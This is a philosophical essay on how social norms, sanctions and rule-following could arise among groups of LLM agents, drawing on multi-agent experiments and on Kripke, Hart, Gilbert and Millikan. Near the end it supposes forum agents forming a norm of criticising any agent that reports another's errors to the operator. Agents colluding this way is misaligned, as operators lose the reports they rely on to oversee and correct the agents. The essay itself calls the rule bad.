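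Reliable punishment can support almost any rule. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose a group's rule is to wear a red bandanna, and each member loses 1 point a day by wearing it and nobody benefits. If members fine anyone without a bandanna 3 points, and also fine anyone who fails to impose that penalty, each of them does better by wearing one. This also holds if the rule harms everyone, as long as the fine is greater than what a member loses by obeying. In a 2017 experiment cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, punishment by peers kept inefficient norms in place among people. Punishment can explain why a norm lasts, but not why the group has that norm rather than another.

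Sanctions don't explain all compliance. People often follow norms when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught, and anthropologists have described social norms that involve no sanctions. A penalty's effect also depends on what people take it to mean. *Punish and Voice*, which combined an experiment on people with a simulation, compared punishment alone, messages alone and the two together, and found that punishment increased cooperation more when it came with a message about the norm. The message did not make the fine larger, so the loss of points alone cannot explain the difference.

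### Norms without payoffs

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a person as something like a language model with a memory that acts by predicting what comes next, not by weighing payoffs. The theory is about humans, but it describes LLM agents more literally.

In an example from Leibo and colleagues, the model is given text saying that Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation of the text is that she eats the apple, and that prediction becomes her action. If her memory also contains the line "It is forbidden to eat apples", she becomes more likely to eat the banana. If there were a plate instead of the banana, her memory would not need a line against eating it, because the model's training already covers that. They call this process predictive pattern completion.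 In social situations, it amounts to working out what kind of situation this is and what a person like oneself does in it.

A person modelled this way can still pursue a goal. If the text mentions a goal of maximising profits, the model will probably continue it with a profitable plan, because it has learned from business writing. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat calculating the best option as one more practice that some communities teach and enforce. For instance, an economics paper that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory is likely to be rejected.

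One definition of convention comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who held that people reproduce conventional patterns because of the "weight of precedent". For example, people shake hands because others did so before them, and they would bow if those others had bowed. Lewis's definition required particular preferences and common knowledge, but this one requires only that people would act differently if the behavior they copied had been different.

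Leibo and colleagues define a test for whether an agent is sensitive to convention. The test replaces a fraction f of the agent's memories of people doing one thing in a given situation with memories of people doing something else. The agent is sensitive to convention if replacing all of them (f = 1) makes the old action less likely and the new one more likely. In the version that allows for context, the new action must also become steadily more likely as f rises.

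Nobody can edit a person's memories in this way, but for an LLM agent it only means changing some text. The letter game already comes close to such a test. A Llama 3.1 agent was more likely to name M when more of its remembered partners had said M, as the definition requires. But the agents' records also showed the points they had won, so precedent may not have been the only cause. De Marzo's agents followed a majority without any reward, which is better evidence that other agents' behaviour can be enough to make an agent conform.

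In this theory, a sanction is an utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval, and it works by informing people about how they or others should behave. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave and may repeat the criticism. The remark does not punish the prime minister, who will never hear of it.

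On this account, behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Only the sanctioning has to be conventional, so a norm can exist even if most people don't follow it. For example, a park full of litter can have a norm against littering if people there have learned from precedent to scold those who do it. The pattern must also be widespread enough to apply between strangers, which excludes a family's way of celebrating birthdays and might exclude a habit of scolding shared by only a dozen agents.

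Some evidence suggests that people learn how to sanction. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, the rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies. The study tested whether people pick up such rules by watching others punish, and found that they do.

Leibo and colleagues make, but do not test, two conjectures about groups of pattern-completing agents. The first is that a group with established norms will tend to keep them, because each rebuke encourages members to comply and sets another precedent for rebuking. The second is that newcomers will adopt the group's norms, because they see which behaviour attracts disapproval.

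The first conjecture may fail if training favours a different pattern. In the letter game, Llama 3.1 groups that started out sharing Q abandoned it for M. This does not refute the conjecture, which is about norms, because Q was a convention without sanctions. But it shows that unanimous precedent is not always enough to keep a pattern in place.

Leibo and colleagues' theory suggests a reason. It distinguishes explicit norms, which a person can put into words and keeps in memory, from implicit norms, which repeated experience has built into the network itself. They think implicit norms usually prevail when the two conflict, much as retraining a language model changes its behaviour more reliably than prompting it does. The agents in the letter game could learn only from their prompts while they played, so whatever they learned had to compete with what training had already built in.

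### Is the theory too flexible?

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rival theories based on payoffs, which need both an agent that maximises something and a modeller who decides what each outcome is worth. Their complaint about assigning these values is fair, because in the dilemma above a fine of 3 points supports cooperation and a fine of 1 does not, yet it is hard to say how many points a disapproving look is worth.

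The claim to simplicity is less convincing. A language model has billions of parameters, learned from text by people who already follow norms and respond to incentives. The theory therefore starts with much of what other theories try to explain. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach explains less about how culture began. A model that can continue almost any text can also produce almost any behaviour, so reproducing a known finding is weak support for the theory. It would be more persuasive if the theory predicted something that a payoff model would not.

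Leibo and colleagues' formal definition of a sanction also covers too much. It counts as a sanction any information from others that reverses which of two actions an agent is more likely to take. If a colleague tells me that the canteen has run out of soup, I will probably choose the salad instead, but the colleague has not disapproved of my choosing soup. The informal definition avoids this problem by requiring approval or disapproval, but they must then explain how an agent recognises them. They answer that people learn what counts as disapproval by convention too.

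Norms that appear to have no sanctions are less of a problem for this theory than for one based on fines, because frowns and gossip also count as sanctions. The theory also easily explains why people follow norms when nobody is watching. On this account, they do what people like them do, without calculating the chance of being caught.

The deepest disagreement with Bicchieri is over whether a social norm requires anyone to believe that others ought to conform. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement is very simple. People like what is familiar, so they tend to be friendly towards those who behave in familiar ways and unfriendly towards those who don't. If everyone in a large population reacted like this, and learned from precedent how to express these reactions, the population would have a social norm by Leibo and colleagues' definition but not by Bicchieri's, even if no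 member had a view about what others should do.

The accounts also differ on what it would take to end a norm:

| Account | What a norm is | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Bicchieri | A rule that people prefer to follow because of what they expect of one another | People stop believing that others follow the rule, or that others expect them to |
| Norms as equilibria | A stable outcome of a game | Breaking the rule becomes worthwhile, or enough players move to another equilibrium together |
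| Leibo and colleagues | Behaviour that a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages | New precedents for sanctioning outweigh the old ones |

### Learning to enforce a pointless taboo

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied punishment among agents that had no language. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), so they could not have inherited norms from human writing. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, moved around a grid and ate berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry was worth only 1 point to it. This delay made it hard for agents to learn which kind was poisonous.

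An agent could also fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. Some populations had no rules. In others, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the others in a different colour, and anyone who hit it while it was marked received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In a third group of populations, eating one harmless berry also marked the agent. The researchers called this extra taboo a "silly rule".

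Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, they learned first to punish marked agents and only then to leave the forbidden berries alone. This order makes sense because eating a harmless but forbidden berry gains an agent 4 points and risks losing 35, so it remains worthwhile until the chance of being punished reaches about 11 per cent.

Populations with the silly rule avoided the poison better than those with only the useful one. They had more violations to practise on early in training and, unlike some populations with a single taboo, did not go back to shooting at unmarked agents once they had learned to hit only marked ones. But the silly rule raised the group's total score only in the middle stages of training, because punishment also lowers that score. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior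 in artificial agents* (2022), concludes that apparently pointless rules can help a group indirectly by teaching its members to enforce and comply with norms in general.

The harmless berry is a good example of Boyd and Richerson's "anything else". But the experiment does not explain why agents would punish at a loss to themselves, because the environment gave a bounty to anyone who hit a marked agent. It also supplied the taboos, as Köster and colleagues acknowledge. The result is close to an equilibrium in which agents gain both by obeying the taboo and by punishing breaches. Bicchieri's expectations play no part in it, and precedent does not seem to sustain the sanctioning either. If the bounty stopped, agents would lose 20 points with each shot and would probably learn to stop firing. Köster and Leibo worked on both this study and the later theory that rejects payoffs.

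### Metanorms in conversation

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts Axelrod's model for seven agents running on an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Each agent either took a test honestly, for about 50 points, or cheated, for about 30 more. All the agents then saw the scores and who had cheated, and took turns to speak. A speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. Cheating therefore raised an agent's expected score only if the chance of being punished was less than one in three. The prompt also gave each agent levels of boldness and vengefulness from 1 to 7.

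Groups in which both levels were high punished the most, although some had rounds without any punishment. In two of the ten rounds, almost everyone cheated, and the others punished agents that had punished cheating because they judged that those agents were disrupting order. In two more rounds, a cheater retaliated against an agent that had punished another cheater.

Horiguchi and colleagues interpret this as the natural emergence of a metanorm, and Anagnou and Salge likewise describe agents that punish those who fail to punish. In the rounds the paper describes, however, the agents did almost the reverse and penalised others for punishing. This could count as a metanorm in a broad sense, because it is a reaction to how others enforce a rule, but it protected cheating. Punishment supported whatever most of the group was doing, as Boyd and Richerson's argument would suggest.

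A further experiment gave each agent a short written personality instead of the two numbers. After each of 40 generations, the model reworded the personalities of the more successful agents to create new ones. Cheats quickly disappeared in two of the five trials, but in another a large share of the agents kept cheating. The outcome depended partly on the personalities the group started with.

### Donors that can punish

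Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether groups could develop a norm of generosity. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each. In every round, half the agents decided how much to give a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a gift could benefit the giver only if agents other than the recipient rewarded it. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading those of the survivors. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

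An agent that gives little in this game may be selfish, or it may be punishing a partner who was selfish earlier. To help donors tell these apart, the researchers showed them what the recipient had last given, what the agent that received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. When donors saw only one step, cooperation increased less among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. The longer history may have helped them recognise justified punishment, but it also gave them more information about how generous the population was.

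Average wealth rose over the generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation grows only if it starts above some level. That would fit the dilemma with fines, where cooperating benefits an agent only if enough others do, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups improved little, and GPT-4o groups became less generous.

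In a second version, donors could also spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's:

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the option on average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Changed little |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell substantially |

The Claude groups became richer although they punished only a handful of times across all their runs. Perhaps the threat of punishment was enough. The prompt also warned each agent that others might punish it, and reading that sentence may have changed the strategies the agents wrote. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the Claude runs varied a lot. All three models date from 2024 and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the comparison between them is now mainly of historical interest.

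Anagnou and Salge object that experimenters build the stakes into studies of this kind, so the payoffs largely determine the outcomes. Vallinder and Hughes did tell the agents that their goal was to finish with as many units as possible. But the three models produced different results under the same payoffs, so training must have contributed something too.

### Disapproval as a number and as a sentence

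*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) studied milder reactions to norm violations. It simulated a pandemic with 100 reinforcement-learning agents and set a norm in advance that infected agents should stay out of public places. An agent that broke the norm could face quarantine, a warning or a hint of coldness. Societies that used hints as well as quarantine adopted the norm faster. The simulation required a value for each reaction. An agent lost 1 point for quarantine, while a warning counted for 50 per cent of that and a hint for 30 per cent. Leibo and colleagues object to choosing numbers like these, since nobody has measured how much a cold look matters compared with a quarantine order.

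LLM agents can express disapproval in words. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), Ren, Cui and colleagues placed such agents in a small simulated town. A few of them, the "norm entrepreneurs", started with personal norms such as not smoking indoors. Each norm was a sentence in the agent's database, with an importance score. Agents compared what they saw with their own norms, decided whether to speak up about a breach, and considered whether to adopt norms they heard from others. In every run, all the agents came to accept some of these norms and act on them, and conflicts almost disappeared. One habitual smoker gradually accepted the rule against smoking indoors and later reminded another agent of it.

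That reminder is a sanction in the ordinary sense, though no points were at stake. The database holds what each agent itself accepts, whereas Bicchieri's normative expectations concern what others want. The behaviour looks more like the pattern Leibo and colleagues describe, in which agents learn from others what to disapprove of. But Ren and colleagues built in the step that makes every agent look for breaches and consider objecting. Removing that step but keeping the agents' memories of earlier rebukes would show whether precedent alone could keep them rebuking one another.

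## What makes a departure from a pattern a mistake

To rebuke someone is to treat what they did as wrong, but many departures from a pattern are not wrong. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The difference, about 43 arcseconds a century by modern measurements, was unexplained until Albert Einstein's new theory of gravity in 1915. Nobody thought the planet had made a mistake, but a driver who keeps to the right in London has made one, and the rule about keeping left still stands.

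If a researcher predicts that the next agent in the letter game will say Q and it says M, the researcher, like the astronomer, has made a wrong prediction. The agent also loses 50 points, but it can lose something without breaking a rule, as people do when they go out without an umbrella and get wet. The agent would be wrong in the way the driver is only if the group had a standard of correctness as well as a record of saying Q.

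### Many rules fit the same record

The simplest proposal is that a rule is just a regularity in behavior, so any departure from the regularity breaks the rule. The philosopher Robert Brandom calls this view regularism in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and objects that any finite record of behavior fits many regularities. Whatever an agent does next will continue some of them and break others, so irregularity cannot be what makes an action a mistake.

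A group of LLM agents might answer posts on a forum where every post so far, and every reply they have given, has been in English. Their replies fit both the rule "use English" and the rule "match the thread". When the first Spanish thread appears, a Spanish reply is a mistake under the first rule, and an English reply is a mistake under the second.

Real agents meet cases that past behaviour does not settle. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, analysed 122,438 posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents. They found that 88.8 per cent were in English and 0.5 per cent in Spanish, and they list nine languages. Suppose a rule sets the reply language for threads in each of these nine languages, choosing from the same nine. An all-English record shows only how the rule treats English threads, so 9⁸ rules, or about 43 million, fit it. Adding one Spanish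 thread reduces the number to about 4.8 million. Even a record with a thread in every language would fit rules under which the reply language changes at some future date.

Saul Kripke raised the same difficulty about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), an interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents the argument through someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and who, when asked for 68 + 57, answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for small numbers and 5 for all others, in which case the right answer is 5.

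Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, but he thought there should be some fact about the person that refutes it. The person's past answers don't refute it, since they fit both functions. The person may have learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that instruction too. Simplicity can guide a choice between two hypotheses about what someone meant, but the sceptic wants to know what fact the hypotheses are about.

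An instruction in an agent's prompt such as "Always reply in English" doesn't specify whether the agent may quote a Spanish poem or link to a page in Spanish. The operator could add an instruction about quotations, then another about what counts as a quotation, and so on. Brandom argues that regulism, his name for the view that every norm rests on an explicit rule, leads to this regress.

The view that the rule depends on what the agents would do has trouble accounting for mistakes. Claims about what people would do are hard to check, but a researcher can show a Spanish thread to a thousand copies of an agent and count the replies. If 930 copies reply in Spanish, the researcher knows what the agents tend to do, but not whether the other 70 made a mistake or whether the 930 did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the error problem. A person who always forgets to carry will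 say that 19 + 19 is 28. If that person's dispositions determined what they meant by "plus", the answer would be correct, because they would be calculating some other function.

Dispositions also don't cover every case. Most numbers are too large for anyone to add, and some threads are too long for any model to read. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay on the way there, and that a person might likewise be disposed to add numbers no one could reach. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would still be the same kind of object if it arrived, while a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. Boghossian adds that a person with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that the person has the potential to do so now.

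Kripke also considered the idea that a person who adds is like an adding machine. Machines break down, and he thought that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. That is a fair answer for a calculator but less useful for a language model, whose developers train it on huge amounts of text and may never have considered what it should do with the first Spanish thread on an English forum.

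### Hart on habits and rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what a group needs, in addition to regular behaviour, before it has a rule. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he compares people who go to the cinema on Saturday nights with people among whom men must bare their heads in church. Both groups behave regularly, but Hart finds three differences:

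1. Where there is a rule, members criticise departures from it and put pressure on people to conform. A habit can exist without any criticism.
2. Most members regard a departure as a good reason for criticism, and this includes most of those who receive it.
3. At least some members look on the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. Hart calls this the internal aspect of rules.

Hart illustrates the internal aspect with chess. An observer could record that all players move the queen in the same way. The players also have views about how everyone should move it, which show when they criticise others and themselves, accept criticism, and use words like "ought" and "wrong". Hart denies that the internal aspect is a matter of feelings, because people can accept a rule without feeling any compulsion. He also refuses to say how many members of a group must treat the behaviour as a standard,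 and compares the question to how many hairs a bald man may have.

The shared letter is a habit in Hart's sense. He remarks that people with a common habit need not know that it is common, and the agents in the letter game knew of only one other player. In the prompt, the researchers asked each agent to predict the next move, which is an observer's task. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on Hart describe such an observer, for whom a red light is simply a sign that people will stop.

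The agents on the forum could also correct one another. Suppose one of them answers the Spanish thread in Spanish, and another objects that "we" reply in English here. The first agent apologises, restates the rule and posts an English version. This is plausible, because the smoker in Ren and colleagues' simulated town came to remind another agent of the rule against smoking indoors.

Whether this is enough for Hart depends on what accepting a rule involves. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), interprets acceptance as a commitment to follow the rule, to criticise people who do not, not to object to such criticism, and to express it in words like "ought". People may make this commitment for any reason. For example, a judge may apply the law only to collect a salary. Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid penalties, does not accept it.

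On this reading, LLM agents could accept a rule, provided their behaviour reflects a lasting disposition towards it. A single apology is poor evidence of such a disposition, since models trained to be agreeable apologise easily. If the first agent would have apologised just as readily after a complaint that it should have used Spanish, it was deferring to whoever spoke last. Ren and colleagues' smoker is somewhat better evidence, because it applied the rule to someone else. But part of that disposition came from the researchers' software, which made every agent look for breaches, rather than from the model.

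### What members must accept or commit themselves to

Other philosophers require more of the members than Hart does. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle first distinguishes two kinds of rule. Regulative rules govern things people could do without the rules, such as driving. Constitutive rules make new kinds of action possible and have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain piece of paper counts as money in a certain country.

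"Reply in English" is a regulative rule, and an agent that replies in Spanish breaks it but has still replied. If the agents treated any post with a particular tag as a vote to close the thread, they would be following a constitutive rule. A post without the tag wouldn't break any rule about voting, because it wouldn't be a vote.

For Searle, paper works as money only because people collectively accept that it has this status. Each person must hold the attitude "we accept", which he thinks does not reduce to a set of separate "I" attitudes. They need not approve of the institution, and in later work Searle preferred to speak of "recognition", which includes going along with it reluctantly. Once people recognise the status, it creates rights and duties, which give them reasons to act that do not depend on what they want.

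The forum agent that wrote "we" would not have satisfied Searle. In his 1980 Chinese room argument, a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for handling Chinese symbols, and his answers look fluent to people outside the room. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and an agent that understands nothing cannot recognise a status. The tagged post could still count as a vote, but only because the people who run the forum recognise it as one.

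Margaret Gilbert bases social rules on commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she hesitates to call a crowd social, because many crowds lack the norms and commitments from which she thinks sociality arises. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead, the other is entitled to object, and neither can properly go off without the other's agreement. Gilbert says the walkers have a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together and which no member can cancel alone. A group has a social rule when its members are jointly committed to upholding it as a body.

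Hart says that members regard their demands for conformity as legitimate, but he doesn't explain what entitles them to make those demands. Disapproval alone is not enough, since I may think your hat looks ridiculous without having any standing to demand that you take it off. Gilbert argues that members have this standing because each owes the others conformity to what they committed themselves to together.

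LLM agents can exchange messages such as "Let's all reply in English" and "Agreed", and a public log can make them known to everyone. This is much closer to a joint commitment than anything in the letter game, where no agent could address another. But a message expresses readiness to commit only if the sender is in fact ready to commit. Also, a person who forgets a promise is still bound by it, but if an operator deletes the log or replaces an agent with a fresh copy, it is far from clear who remains committed. The operator may have ended the agreement without any member's consent.

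Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood define norms through what members think, in *Explaining Norms* (2013). A principle is a norm in a group if two conditions hold:

1. A significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to the principle.
2. A significant proportion of the members know that the first condition holds.

A normative attitude here includes a judgement that people ought to do something and a tendency to disapprove of those who do not. According to Brennan and colleagues, such attitudes serve to make people accountable to one another. Members must hold the attitude themselves, but they need not share any commitment or even follow the principle much. In the study of landlords who wrongly thought that others objected to unmarried tenants, each landlord expected disapproval from the rest, which is close to what Bicchieri requires for a norm. By the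 definition in *Explaining Norms*, there was no norm, because the landlords themselves did not disapprove.

Brennan and colleagues also separate social norms from moral ones. The attitudes behind a social norm depend on a belief that the group has a certain practice, whereas those behind a moral norm do not. "We reply in English here" justifies the rule by the group's practice, so the rule would be a social norm. For the agents to have this norm, many of them would need to judge that replies ought to be in English, and to know that many others judge the same. Their objections and apologies could give them that knowledge, provided that they do make such judgements.

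### When correction supplies the standard

*Norms-like Patterns*, a set of teaching notes, asks whether norms can guide anyone who has no normative attitudes. Some philosophers think so, because they look for the standard of correctness in what people do to one another.

Kripke's own response to the sceptic is similar. He concedes that no fact about a person considered alone makes 125 the right answer, and appeals instead to a practice in which people check one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. We say someone means addition if their answers match ours often enough and their wrong answers are not often as bizarre as 5.

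John Haugeland described a still simpler mechanism. In his account, members of a community tend to act like their neighbours and to suppress behaviour that differs. Over time, their dispositions cluster, and the clusters serve as standards. The members don't need to think of them as standards or have beliefs about rules, so agents that object to Spanish replies, and use less Spanish when others object, have most of what Haugeland requires. The smoker's conversion would also count, whatever was going on inside the model.

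But a finite record of objections can also fit more than one rule. Suppose the agents have only ever objected to French replies in English threads. Those objections fit "use English" and "match the thread" equally well. Brandom saw this problem. He holds that norms come from the way people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect, but he adds that this treatment can itself be correct or incorrect, so a regularity in corrections is not enough to establish a norm. His account therefore explains norms only in terms of further norms.

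Another possibility is that there was no answer until the Spanish thread arrived. George Wilson, discussing Kripke, suggests that what people mean "gets settled only over the course of time". If the agents protest at the Spanish reply and at later ones like it, they have made "use English" their rule. This seems to me the most natural description of the case, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection that Wilson's view faces the same sceptical challenge. A drawback is that the first agent to reply in Spanish was not wrong when it did so. Either its reply became wrong afterwards, or the reply only prompted a rule that applies to later agents.

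Copies of one model raise a problem that human communities do not, because an agent that makes a mistake is likely to meet others that would have made the same one. Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure that its report is true. If 24 agents have the same training and read the same thread, their agreement is similarly weak evidence that they are right. Corrections are stronger evidence of a mistake when they come from agents with different records or different models, because these can notice something that the first agent was bound to miss.

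### Functions as a natural standard

A heart that stops beating has malfunctioned even if nobody objects. Ruth Millikan, who also explained conventions by the weight of precedent, built a theory of error on cases like this in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart's proper function is to pump blood because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, kept their owners alive to produce offspring with hearts. Proper function can differ from typical behaviour, since a sperm cell's function is to fertilise an egg and nearly all sperm cells fail to do so.

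In a 1990 paper, Millikan used this idea against Kripke's sceptic. A male hoverfly that sees a passing speck turns and darts towards where it could intercept a female. The flights of past males fit countless rules. But their ancestors reproduced because they turned in ways that brought them to females, and a rule that differs from this one in some untried case does not help explain their success. A fly that turns the wrong way has made an error by this standard, even if it was disposed to turn that way.

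LLM agents have a comparable history, since training strengthens some tendencies and weakens others. Suppose developers rewarded a model's English replies because raters could understand them. The tendency to reply in English then survived because the replies were understood, so an English reply to readers who know only Spanish fails to do what the tendency is for. Millikan's approach therefore lets us choose between the two rules in a case where the record alone does not. It does not settle the matter if the readers are other agents that understand both languages equally well.

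The approach applies even to the letter game. An agent keeps saying Q because Q has matched its partners' letters, so an M that matches nothing fails to do what sustains the usage. This is a real standard of error that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or objections.

A standard set by a function is not yet a norm of the group. A failing heart is not accountable to other hearts, and an agent that says M in the letter game owes its partner no explanation. When a function comes from training, the standard reflects what developers rewarded, so an agent can violate it by doing exactly what every other agent in its group expects. Because things have functions, nature contains errors as well as regularities, but functions alone don't explain why Hart's churchgoers and Gilbert's walkers hold one another responsible for errors.

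### Turner's doubt

In *Explaining the Normative* (2010), the sociologist and philosopher Stephen Turner argues that the search for a normative element is a mistake. An anthropologist can explain why people avoid a forbidden place by citing their belief in the taboo and their treatment of those who ignore it. The explanation does not require that the place really is taboo. Turner treats norms the same way. Once an explanation includes people's belief that they are bound, the habits they acquire and their reactions to one another, the norm itself explains nothing further. He calls ideas like taboo "good bad theories" because they help people coordinate even though they are false as explanations.

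The forum suits his argument because a researcher can record every word the agents read and wrote, and can rerun the thread with any of them changed. If the objection and the apology follow from the model and the text, then adding that the Spanish reply really was a mistake doesn't help predict anything more.

One reply is that a researcher who calls one message an objection and another an apology has already relied on norms, because the words alone don't make a message either one. Turner can answer that an observer only needs to know how speakers use those words, which is another fact about habits. This answer is good enough for most purposes, including prediction.

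But Turner's argument weakens Hart's account less than it may appear to. For Hart, a group has a rule when its members behave and think in certain ways, and Turner accepts that they do. Hart never proposed the rule as an extra cause of their conduct and attitudes. The argument is a more serious problem for Brandom, who holds that purely non-normative terms can't capture what a norm is.

In an earlier book, *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), Turner also questioned the idea that members of a group share some hidden rule. He argued that people learn from different examples and corrections, so they probably end up with different habits that produce similar behaviour. This is plausible for agents that run on different models. Copies of one model are an exception, because they all contain the same numbers, which training produced. But they did not get those numbers from one another, so what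 they share is not a practice of the group.

### Do the agents have attitudes?

Searle, Gilbert, and Brennan and colleagues all require something in the members' minds, so their verdict on the forum depends on whether a language model can have it. Hart's verdict depends on this only if accepting a rule takes more than having the dispositions that Shapiro lists. Haugeland's and Millikan's verdicts do not depend on it, and neither do those of researchers who define norms without reference to psychology.

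The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide whether a system has beliefs and desires. He pointed out that people predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move, not by studying its circuits. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour reliably and no other method does so as simply. He held that there is no further fact about whether it "really" has them.

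The stance makes testable predictions about the forum. If an agent believes replies should be in English, the stance predicts that it will use English in tomorrow's French thread, object when another agent uses German even if nobody has mentioned the rule for a week, and stop objecting once the group drops the rule. An agent that does all this has the attitude in Dennett's sense. An agent that apologises after every complaint lacks it, because we can predict its behaviour better by assuming that it goes along with the latest speaker.

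The experiments on conformity suggest that the result will vary from model to model. Some of the models that Bito et al. tested changed their votes when colleagues would see them, as one would expect from a group member that cares about its reputation. Llama 3.1 8B voted the same way whether or not colleagues would see its votes, so attributing that concern to it would not help predict them.

In 1981 Ned Block, a critic of this approach, described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up what to say. From outside it would seem intelligent, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Such a machine could not fit in the universe. A language model is not one, since it can respond sensibly to threads unlike any it has seen. The example still shows why many philosophers want to know how a system produces its behaviour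 before they credit it with attitudes. Searle's objection goes further, because it would apply to any program, however it worked.

It is also unclear whose attitudes these are. Li and colleagues adopt the intentional stance towards the agents on Moltbook, but they also follow Murray Shanahan in comparing language models to "chameleons" that take on a persona to suit the context. If a model is playing a helpful forum member, the belief that replies should be in English may belong to the character rather than to the model, and another prompt would produce a character with the opposite belief.

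This matters less for Hart than for Brennan and colleagues. A judge who applies the law for a salary is also playing a role, but Brennan and colleagues have to count the members who hold an attitude, and it is unclear whether 24 characters running on one model are 24 members. For questions about who objects to whom, the characters are the sensible unit, because each has its own record and the others respond to it separately. That doesn't settle the original question of whether a character can judge at all.

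Some philosophers would lower the requirements. AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, argues that being able to hold a conversation is enough to make a chatbot a social agent, and that social agency comes in degrees. He notes that GPT-4 recognised implied meanings in 84 per cent of test dialogues, compared with 86 to 92 per cent for people. For instance, it correctly interpreted "I have to babysit" as declining a party invitation. He argues that critics are wrong to require beliefs and intentions first, because social agency does not need them.

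Even if he is right, the forum agents may not have accepted a rule. Hart distinguished people who accept a rule from observers who report that others do. An anthropologist, for example, can discuss a community's rules fluently without holding anyone to them. Conversation shows that an agent can talk about "use English", but the agent may still have no stake in whether anyone does.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency emerges from interactions in which people hold one another accountable, rather than being located inside an individual. In their account, it can also vary with the observer and the setting. This fits the forum fairly well, because an agent that objects to another's reply treats the other as answerable for it. But if agency varies with the observer, a group of agents may count as accountable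 members to one another and as software to the people who run the site.

I think Dennett's test is the right one for deciding whether to explain a group's behaviour by its norms, because researchers can apply it and models can fail it. Agents that passed would meet Brennan and colleagues' two conditions in the limited sense that attributing attitudes to them predicts what they do. Searle would call them a simulation of a group with a norm, and no further evidence about their behaviour could prove him wrong.

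### A norm that nobody ought to follow

Whether anyone should reply in English is a separate question. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin wrote that "the existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another" (quoted in INFLIBNET's *The Philosophy of HLA Hart*). Hart thought the same of social rules. People can accept a rule out of tradition or a wish to fit in and still realise that it is morally objectionable. Gaus (2014), in a review of *Explaining Norms*, calls norms "created, not discovered", and groups can create bad ones.

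Suppose the agents on the forum come to criticise any agent that reports another's errors to the operator, and agents accept this criticism when they receive it. On Shapiro's reading of Hart, the group has a rule against reporting. This does not mean that an agent ought to keep quiet, but the rule exists even though it is a bad one. An operator who denied that it exists might overlook the pressure that was stopping the reports.

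An obligation can also exist without a norm. Ronald Dworkin's example was a vegetarian in a society where almost everyone eats meat, who says that we have a duty not to kill animals for food. Whether or not the vegetarian is right, this claim doesn't describe the society's rules. Hart later accepted that his account covers only rules that depend on a group's practice.

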